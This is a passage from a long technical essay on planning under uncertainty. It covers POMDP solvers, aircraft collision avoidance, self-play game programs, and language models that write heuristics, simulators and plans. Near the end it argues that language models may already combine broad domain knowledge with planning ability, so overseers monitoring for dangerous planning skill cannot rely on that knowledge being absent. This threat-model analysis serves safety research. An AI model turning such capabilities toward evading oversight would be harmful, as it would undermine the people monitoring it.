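POMCP without hints scored higher than the simpler method with them. The hints added 100 points to the simpler method but only a little over 40 to POMCP, so better search made up for much of the lack of hints. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, that a general planner achieves little without an expert's heuristics. However, nobody knows the optimal score for PocMan, so both versions may be far from it.

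Results from the game Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ states, suggest why search could replace the hints. Ships may not touch, even diagonally, so the hint ruled out firing at squares diagonally next to a hit. With this hint, POMCP sank all the ships more than 25 moves sooner than random fire at the permitted squares. Without it, POMCP did almost as well when it had more simulations per move. The simulator followed the same placement rule, so simulated shots at the squares ruled out by the hint always missed, and the average results gave POMCP the same information. The search tree added little in Battleship, since simulation without it scored nearly as well.

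But "without domain knowledge" only meant without hints about actions. Both versions had an exact simulator of the game, including the rules for how the ghosts move. Silver and Veness also wrote special procedures to keep the planner from running out of plausible particles, such as swapping two ships or moving a ghost. The experiment therefore tests whether a planner needs expert heuristics, but because every version had a good model, it can't show whether a planner could do without one.

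### Collision avoidance for aircraft

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), is an early report on the method. Leslie Kaelbling, who coauthored the paper on the tiger problem, contributed to the report.

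The existing system, TCAS, follows a large set of handwritten rules that assume pilots will respond in a standard way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller who had given the opposite instruction. TCAS did not detect that one pilot was not complying, so it never reversed its advice to the other.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how ACAS X replaces the rules with a computed table. The engineers supplied a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision, a small penalty to each advisory, and further penalties to reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. They divided the possible positions and velocities into as many as 10 million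 discrete states. Dynamic programming then worked backward from the moment of a potential collision, as in a finite-horizon MDP. This took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

The biggest simplification is to compute the table as if the exact positions of both aircraft were known. The system accounts for uncertainty only in flight, when it estimates a probability for each state once a second and uses those probabilities to consult the table. Like QMDP, this method never chooses an action to gather information. That probably does little harm here, because the sensors keep reporting regardless of what the pilot does.

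Planning still produced behavior that nobody had written into the model. In a simplified illustration, the optimal policy issues no advisory in the last five seconds before a potential collision. Advisories carry a penalty, and by then the pilot presumably has no time to act on one.

*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC, lists versions of the system for airliners, helicopters, and large and small drones, and reports billions of hours of simulated flight. Such tests can expose a bad lookup table only to the extent that the simulated pilots behave like real ones.

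### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

SARSOP is still the usual standard for small and moderate problems, according to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025). That paper introduces a solver that also plans in advance but needs only a simulator. On seven benchmarks, it nearly matched SARSOP on the smaller problems, and on all but one of the large or continuous problems it was competitive with the best online planners, which had three seconds to plan each action.

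Other recent work speeds up the search with parallel hardware. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) presents VOPP, which runs tens of thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. On three benchmarks with many states, actions and observations, it was at least 20 times as efficient as HyP-DESPOT, the leading parallel version of DESPOT, and on some more than 100 times as fast. Graphics processors are less suitable when simulations branch in different ways, because groups of threads must execute the same instruction together. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) therefore uses ordinary processors to plan for self-driving cars in real time.

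The curse of history remains despite these speedups. With 5 actions and 30 observations, each extra step multiplies the number of histories by 150, so making a planner 100 times as fast does not let it search even one step further if it has to consider every history. Most of the progress since exact value iteration has come from considering only some of them.

*VOiLA* (2026) replaces the handwritten simulator with diffusion models, neural networks that learn from data to generate samples. It notes that older solvers can also use learned models, but inefficiently, because they were built to run simulations one after another.

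### What the engineers supplied

| Solver or system | What people supplied | What guided the search |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI | Full table of probabilities and rewards, starting belief | Simulated steps from the starting belief |
| SARSOP | Full table of probabilities and rewards, starting belief | Bounds computed from the table |
| POMCP | Exact simulator, procedures for new particles | Average rewards in simulation, with optional hints |
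| DESPOT | Simulator | Bounds on value, either general or written for the problem |
| VOPP | Simulator that runs on a graphics processor | Average rewards in parallel simulations |
| VOiLA | Training data for a learned model | Simulations with the learned model |
| ACAS X | Model of aircraft and pilots, division into states, costs | No search, since the planner evaluates every state |

In every case, people supplied either a model or the data to learn one. Expert heuristics were less necessary, because the solvers could often compute a usable substitute from the model. This works only to the extent that the model is accurate, and building an accurate model can take a lot of judgment, as it did for ACAS X. The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots always comply, but the ACAS X engineers did not. If they had, dynamic programming would have taken the same 10 minutes to compute a table that was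 optimal for perfectly compliant pilots rather than real ones.

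## Go, Stratego and heuristics learned by self-play

The rules of a board game are a complete and exact model of the game, so researchers can use board games to test whether an agent with a good model also needs people to supply heuristics. Go players take years to learn which positions are promising. A program that learned this from the rules alone would show that a general method can sometimes produce its own heuristics.

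### Go on boards of any size

Complexity theorists generalize Go to n-by-n boards and ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. In *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, Wolfe credits David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser with proving this problem PSPACE-hard, and J. M. Robson with later proving it EXP-complete under Japanese rules. Robson's 1983 theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can play perfectly on boards of every size, even if P equals PSPACE.

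Go's difficulty is another case of the curse of dimensionality. Each point on an n×n board is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^(n²) arrangements of stones.

The theorem also depends on the rules. Japanese rules forbid immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position, but they allow longer cycles. Under rule sets that forbid repeating any earlier position, the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game, and Robson's proof fails. For those rules, Robson showed only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and solvable with exponential memory.

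Robson's theorem describes only how the work of playing perfectly grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't apply to the 19-by-19 board that people play on. That board has at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². A table with the best move for each one exists mathematically, and a program that looked up its moves there would need only a fixed number of steps. Nobody could store such a table, but the theorem isn't the reason. A champion also only has to play better than its opponents in the positions that come up, not perfectly in every position.

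### One round of improvement in backgammon

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested a way to improve any backgammon player. For each legal move, their program plays out the rest of the game many times with random dice rolls, using the original player to choose all later moves for both sides. It then makes the move with the best average result. This is one round of Howard's policy iteration, applied only to the positions that arise in the real game.

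The table shows the average points lost per move, compared with the best move, on about 800 test positions. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move.

| Original player | Alone | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Simple network with added noise, about beginner level | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Simple network, weak intermediate level | 0.040 | 0.012 |
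| Simple network with a few expert features | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| TD-Gammon, strong advanced level | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Simulation reduced every player's errors by a factor of 2.5 to 6.6, and stronger players tended to gain more. For TD-Gammon, a slower network that had learned by playing against itself, the simulations stopped after seven steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. The test was also graded using TD-Gammon's judgments, so its result may be too favorable.

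With simulation, the random player still lost about twice as much per move as the beginner-level network did without it. Even with a perfect model and a supercomputer, a single round of simulation could not make up for the lack of a heuristic. One decision also required about a million moves by the original player.

### Repeating the improvement

The next step is to treat the improved player as the new original player and improve it again. Doing this directly would take far too much computation, because each of the million moves in a simulation would itself require a million moves. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind (2017), avoids this problem by training a neural network to predict the search's result. The network then gives roughly the improved answer in a single step, and the next search starts from there.

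Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its prediction of the winner. At first its weights are random.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one moves through the search tree by choosing the move with the highest average value so far plus a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has tried that move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the simulation ends.
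3. The program picks its move at random, favoring the moves that the search tried most often.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and v moves closer to z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The last step minimizes the following quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

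Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%, but the search uses 300 of its 1,600 simulations on the first and 1,100 on the second. Training then raises the second move's probability toward 69%. The search resembles the one in POMCP, except that the network's estimates replace random play.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program.

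*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates top professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800, so the learned heuristic was not superhuman by itself. The open-source program KataGo shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates its rating at about 2,738 without search and 4,500 with 512 simulations per move.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, beat it within a day of training. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm but also relied on human games and handwritten features. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not need expert heuristics, though they might have saved time. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are capturing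 sequences that beginners learn early.

Self-play works partly because Go gives useful feedback from the start. Even two random players finish a game, and one of them wins. The opponent then improves along with the learner, so the games stay close enough to be informative. The same method could fail on a problem without these properties. In the 50-step tree with a single reward, a learner that started with random choices would have about one chance in 40 million of seeing the reward in 29 million tries. Even a good representation of the states might not help it, as the theorems on value features showed.

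The learned judgment can also be unreliable in positions that rarely occur in self-play. The 2022 paper on adversarial policies describes programs trained specifically to exploit KataGo, which won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. These programs play Go badly by ordinary standards, but they lead KataGo into positions that it misjudges. Beating every human opponent is therefore much weaker evidence of near-perfect play than it may seem.

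### From given rules to learned models

AlphaZero applies nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list the domain knowledge they gave AlphaZero. It had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs matched the layout of the board. The programmers set two parameters using the typical number of legal moves and the typical game length. AlphaZero had no opening book, piece values or examples of human play.

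AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. The program needed nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generating the games.

AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose heuristics human experts had refined over many years. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, almost 900 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million, but its learned heuristic made up for the difference.

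MuZero, a 2020 successor to AlphaZero, replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as operating without predefined game rules. The model predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the likely next moves, which the search uses, and does not reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at chess and shogi and also learned to play Atari video games.

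MuZero still learned by playing the real games. A program with the exact rules determined the result of each action and gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero therefore shows that an agent can learn a model good enough for planning if it can act in the environment easily and often.

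DreamerV3 is more general, and Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, used a single configuration of it on more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots. DreamerV3 learns to predict how its environment will respond, then improves its policy using sequences of events it predicts. Its model keeps a running summary of past observations, which serves much the same purpose as a belief state.

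One task was to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, which requires a long series of preparatory steps. DreamerV3 succeeded without human demonstrations in 100 million environment steps, or about 58 days at the game's normal speed. However, the designers rewarded the agent for obtaining each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, including the diamond itself, and made blocks break faster than usual. The intermediate rewards indicated which steps were useful, so people still supplied part of the heuristic.

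### Hidden pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Earlier search methods for poker require too much computation when this much information is hidden.

Stratego is also difficult because the opponent can adapt. In a POMDP, the model fixes the probability of each hidden state, but in Stratego the probability that an advancing piece is a bluff depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and a good opponent bluffs less often if bluffing stops working.

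*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program built to deal with this. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. Both learn from self-play by raising the probability of decisions that tended to lead to wins. A penalty discourages the networks from becoming too predictable, and both the penalty and the size of the updates shrink during training. Without such control, learning in games with hidden information can cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one.

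A third network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play, where the program can check its predictions against the actual pieces afterward. During a match, Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from this network, simulates each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead in each arrangement, and shifts its move probabilities toward the moves with the best average results.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game, while Ataraxos did not adapt. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

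Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, used about 5.5 billion games and cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train. DeepNash reached a top-three ranking on an online Stratego site, according to Google DeepMind (2022), but Sokota and colleagues note that few strong players still used the site. DeepNash later lost to most of the top players it faced at the 2023 world championship.

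Search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, a smaller gain than AlphaGo Zero got from search, although Stratego players randomize so much that rating differences are compressed. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's own move probabilities, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the network's rating without search. The search had exploited quirks in the network's predictions that did not hold against other opponents.

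The same approach produced superhuman play in Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces per player. It also set a record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hanabi is a team problem with separate observations, the type that is NEXP-complete in general. With three players, Ataraxos averaged 24.86 points out of 25. All the players were copies of the program, so the score does not measure how well it would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

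Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game on four GPUs in seven days. It used only wins and losses as reward and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes related work that questions the long-held assumption that algorithms built on game theory would clearly outperform general learning methods in games with hidden information.

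### Is domain knowledge unnecessary or only bought with experience?

These results could mean either that general methods no longer need domain knowledge, or that they still need it but can get it from simulated experience. Few real domains offer that much simulated experience.

| Program and game | What people supplied | What the program learned | Training experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Exact rules | Move probabilities and values | 44 million games |
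| MuZero, Atari | The running game | A model, action probabilities and values | 20 billion frames per game |
| DreamerV3, *Minecraft* | The running game, rewards for twelve items | A model, a policy and values | 100 million steps |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Exact rules in a fast simulator | Setups, moves, values and beliefs about hidden pieces | 163 million games |

The first interpretation is right about expert heuristics. People spent decades refining the heuristics in chess programs, and AlphaZero learned better ones in hours. The computation required for self-play is also falling quickly. Ataraxos needed about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing budget, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo learned Go with about a tenth of the self-play computation of Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero. Part of KataGo's saving came from Go-specific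 features, so some domain knowledge still reduced the experience it needed.

The second interpretation fits the table better, because every program had unlimited access to an exact copy of the environment it would face. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps, while a warehouse manager who places one order a night gets 3,650 in a decade. A simulator could supply billions more, but building it would require estimating how customers behave, which is the domain knowledge the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

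More practice does not correct a simulator's errors. If the simulated sounds in the tiger problem were more reliable than the real ones, an agent could practice for a billion rounds and still open the real doors too soon.

Tesauro and Galperin didn't consider the need for a simulator much of a burden, because nearly all recent successes of reinforcement learning had used one. Those successes may be better evidence of where the method works than of how common good simulators are. Still, suitable domains extend beyond games. Tesauro and Galperin mention elevator control and factory scheduling, and in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated traffic. The policy performed well in tests based on recorded human driving, though it had learned nothing from human data. Such a simulator is feasible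 because the physics of cars and the layout of roads are well understood.

Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that methods like those in Ataraxos could help with business negotiations. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", and people are harder to simulate than Stratego. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, so a player can do well without knowing who the opponent is. A negotiation usually has outcomes that are better or worse for both sides, and no such guarantee applies. A program that had negotiated only with copies of itself might be very good at reaching agreement with them but misjudge what a stranger would accept.

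## Language models as a source of domain models and heuristics

AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn its chess heuristic, and few domains outside games allow that much practice. A large language model's training text already covers chess, warehouses and many other subjects, so it might be able to write a usable domain model or heuristic in minutes. Several groups have tested this by having a language model write the domain knowledge as a program and a standard planner do the search.

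### Heuristics for a planner that knows the rules

In classical planning, the agent sees the full state, each action has only one possible result in a given state, and any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a plan. Planners read the rules in PDDL, a language that specifies which facts each action requires and which it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a standard domain, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. According to *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), deciding whether a PDDL task has a plan is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with exponential memory.

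Some planning heuristics don't require a language model. The widely used FF heuristic, for example, estimates the distance to the goal by solving a much easier version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested a related heuristic that needs only the rules. It ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plans with an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.40 for a neural network built for the purpose.

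Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write domain-specific heuristics as Python functions. The prompt contained the domain's PDDL rules, two sample tasks, and examples of heuristics for other domains. The model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most small training tasks. The selected heuristics solved many more new tasks than the best general-purpose heuristics, even though they ran in a slow Python planner and the general-purpose ones ran in optimized C++.

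Pereira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added a stricter check. They wanted a heuristic that always leads the planner to the goal without backing up. A program looks for a state where no available move lowers the heuristic's estimate. If it finds one, it sends that state to the language model, which writes a new version of the heuristic. This took 3.4 versions per domain on average instead of 25. The table shows how many of the 90 test tasks in each domain each method solved, with a limit of five minutes per task.

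| Domain | FF, planner can back up | Best of 25, planner can back up | Best of 25, planner cannot back up | Repaired heuristic, planner cannot back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 23 | 84 | 90 | 77 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 61 | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Transport | 23 | 54 | 41 | 68 |
| Sokoban | 29 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All ten domains (900 tasks) | 298 | 573 | 430 | 623 |

In Miconic, a planner that can backtrack wastes some time on errors in the heuristic but still solves 83 tasks, while one that cannot backtrack gets stuck in nearly every task. Neither planner produces an invalid plan, because both have the exact rules.

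One such error came up in Blocksworld. Block A is on B, C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, for an estimate of 4. It accounted for the other block being in the way only after the arm lifted one of them, which raised the estimate to 5, so every first move seemed to make things worse. The repaired version accounts for this from the start, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5 when the arm lifts either block.

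The written heuristics added almost nothing in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is PSPACE-complete. The repaired heuristics never got stuck there, but they ran out of time on two thirds of the tasks. Blocksworld has a simple strategy that a language model can write down, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Unless P = PSPACE, Sokoban has no comparable strategy, because no heuristic that is fast to compute can solve every solvable level in a polynomial number of moves.

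Language models can also improve the general methods. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp had a model repeatedly modify heuristics written in C++ and kept the most informative and fastest ones. The resulting heuristics work in any domain and outperform the best heuristics researchers had designed by hand over decades.

### Simulators written from the rules of a game

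In these experiments, people had already written the rules in PDDL. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) instead gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and the records of five games of random play. The model wrote a Python simulator that covered the legal moves, their effects, and the scoring. For games with hidden information, it also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from a player's observations. The researchers turned the recorded games into automatic tests and sent any failures back to the model, up to 500 times. A tree search then used the simulator to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

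One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the other was a tree search that used the true rules. Three of the games in the table were new, so they could not have been in the model's training data. Each pairing played 200 matches.

| Game | Wins over Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins, losses and draws against true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97, 103, 0 |
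| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 189 | 67, 60, 73 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15, 185, 0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 16 | 17, 10, 173 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 16 | 51, 133, 16 |

Connect Four is the clearest success. The language model produced a correct simulator after two requests. Planning with that simulator worked as well as planning with the true rules, and it beat the same language model playing directly. The wins in chess and backgammon are much weaker evidence, because Gemini usually lost by failing to make a legal move, and the players received no list of legal moves.

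Lehrach and colleagues say their agent played about as well as the one with the true rules in all the games without hidden information, but in backgammon it lost 185 of 200 games. Its simulator had predicted more than 99.9% of test moves correctly. One possible cause is that the simulator used wrong probabilities for the dice rolls, which tests of individual moves would not detect.

Errors were more common in games with hidden information. In Hand of War, the simulator was right on 98% of test transitions, yet the agent lost 118 games to Gemini, 50 of them by failing to make a legal move. It also lost to a player that moved at random, 119 games to 66. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the simulator was still wrong on about a quarter of test transitions after 500 requests, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true rules.

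### When a simulator passes its tests but omits a rule

A simulator can have an error that almost never shows up in random games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a rule that decides some games by the pieces remaining at the time limit. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

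When the instructions left this rule out, the language model wrote a simulator without it. The simulator passed every test and was right in at least 98% of the states the planner visited. But a planner without the rule won only 40.4% of its games against one with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the true rules.

If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, N test games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For this rule, five test games all miss it 88% of the time, and 100 all miss it 8% of the time. Rarer rules need far more testing, but a competent opponent may seek out the situations where they apply.

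The language models that Aguilar Martín tested reliably translated written rules into code, but none worked out a missing rule from examples, even when given more examples or ones chosen to show the rule in action. Testing with games between good players finds such errors much faster than testing with random games. In another game, a function for guessing the hidden state passed 8,156 checks on random games, but the player using it then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a good planner exposed the error. However, that planner already had the true rules, which may not be available in a new domain.

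### Learning a POMDP from ten demonstrations

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang et al., 2025) describes the difficulty of specifying accurate models as the bottleneck in using POMDPs. Its system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations and a list of the possible states, actions and observations. A language model writes four short programs for the rewards and the probabilities of starting states, transitions and observations. A planner uses these programs to search over beliefs, and the language model revises the programs after each attempt.

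The check, called coverage, measures the share of recorded events to which the programs give a probability above zero. POMDP Coder matched or beat every alternative on the tiger problem, RockSample and five small grid worlds. The alternatives were copying the demonstrations, estimating a table of probabilities by counting, and asking the language model for each action directly. The copied policy and the table could not handle starting positions that were not in the demonstrations. The language model acting alone often got stuck in loops, walking into the same obstacles.

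Some failures came from events missing from the data. A version that learned only from demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava is deadly. A version without demonstrations often failed to learn that a key opens a door, because it rarely used the key by chance.

Coverage is also a weak test of probabilities. In the tiger problem, a program that makes listening 85% reliable and one that makes it 65% reliable both get a perfect score, because both allow correct and incorrect sounds. But an agent that relies on the first program when the second is accurate opens doors too early. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage rewards overly broad distributions. They tried measuring the difference between distributions instead, but this led to more overfitting.

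A real robot also used the system to search for an apple. In ten demonstrations, the apple was always on a cabinet in one room or a round table in another. The language model turned this pattern into a starting belief, so the robot searched more efficiently than one that treated every location as equally likely. The method requires the true state to become known after each attempt, which is easy when the robot has just found the apple but much harder when the state includes something like a negotiator's private intentions.

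### Language models that plan alone

Language models can also write the whole plan themselves. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced tests based on planning competitions, because success on everyday tasks could come from remembering similar plans. The models of that time did poorly. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found surprisingly slow progress until OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. o1 scored far higher than its predecessors but still well short of perfect. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added that o1 was expensive and offered no guarantee of a correct plan. Combining it with a program that checks plans provided that guarantee and also raised its score.

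In the newest results, from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averages 97% without a planner on four PlanBench sets, two of which use disguised names. GPT-5-mini averages 77% alone and 92% with PDDL and a planner. GPT-5.4 also does much better with PDDL, reaching 100% on three of the four sets.

PlanBench has become too easy for us to learn much more from it. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They also made a second version of each task in which every name is replaced with a random string. This does not affect an ordinary planner, but it removes the clues a language model could get from words like "truck"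 and "drive".

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best ordinary planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The stronger models depend less on familiar names, which probably explains why other tests found larger effects. Success on Blocksworld fell from 67.5% to 40% as Debnath and colleagues renamed more of the facts that describe a state. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models solved none of its renamed Blocksworld tasks when they planned directly.

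A model may recognize a domain from its structure even when the names are random. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. Renaming lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. Its skill therefore does not seem to depend mainly on recall of these particular domains, although it may still rely on planning strategies from its training data.

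Language models can solve some large planning tasks. GPT-5 produced a correct plan of 1,729 steps in the elevator domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) explains that some long plans repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain with repetitive plans, where the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But Scorpion Maidu solved 22 Sokoban tasks to Gemini's 15, and 31 tasks to Gemini's 16 in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers. The planner also used a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per task, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

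### What a limit on written reasoning rules out

Gemini 3.1 Pro could write at most 65,536 tokens of reasoning per task, where a token is a word or part of a word. The amount of computation a language model does for each token is polynomial in the length of the text so far. If the number of tokens is also at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the model is a polynomial-time algorithm. Unless P = PSPACE, no such model can solve every instance of a PSPACE-hard family of problems, however well its developers train it.

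Suppose a model decides a quantified formula by trying every combination of values and needs only one token per combination. With a limit of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, it can handle 16 variables, and doubling the limit adds one more. An ordinary program that tries a million combinations a second handles 30 variables in 18 minutes. A model that can write and run such a program can do the same, but the program's running time still doubles with each added variable.

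When a problem has a suitable structure, better methods can solve far larger instances than trying every combination can. The simple Blocksworld strategy needs at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks. At ten tokens per action, the plan takes about 19,000 tokens, well within the limit.

Other plans are easy to find but too long to write. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at ten tokens per move, 65,536 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. A program of a few lines can print the moves for any number of disks. A model's failure to write out a long solution is therefore weak evidence that it cannot find one.

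A language model that could generate unlimited tokens could in principle solve every problem in PSPACE, even if it could keep only a polynomial amount of text at a time. It could use the same method as the low-memory planner for finite-horizon POMDPs. For a formula with 100 variables, though, it would need about 10³⁰ tokens.

### How cheap the missing knowledge is

When people have already written down the rules, a language model can supply the missing domain knowledge with few requests and at low cost. Lehrach and colleagues' system needed between 2 and 17 requests for each game without hidden information, and Aguilar Martín spent about two dollars on the language model for all the experiments. The planner that used the resulting simulators was a standard tree search that had no built-in knowledge of the games.

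This makes the claim about general decision theory less reassuring, even if it is true. An agent may need domain knowledge to plan well, but a general language model already has a great deal of it, along with planning theory and the ability to write a planner. Researchers who monitor such a system for dangerous planning skill cannot assume it lacks the domain knowledge to use that skill.

The experiments support this mainly for domains with clear written rules. The language models had more trouble with the complicated scoring in gin rummy, and they failed to infer a rule they hadn't been told. POMDP Coder learned from observations, but people first chose the variables describing each environment. None of these tests required accurate probabilities for how a particular person would react, which the negotiator facing a stranger lacks.

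A model trained only on chess games would have no information about warehouses or people. Even within a single domain, what a model learns depends on its training data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined language models trained on correct plans and found that they learned to represent which actions were valid and some facts about the state. They recovered more of the domain's rules when the training data also included random actions that reached a wider range of states. But narrow training is a weak safeguard if the system can query a general language model.

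## The argument from computational hardness to limits on AI

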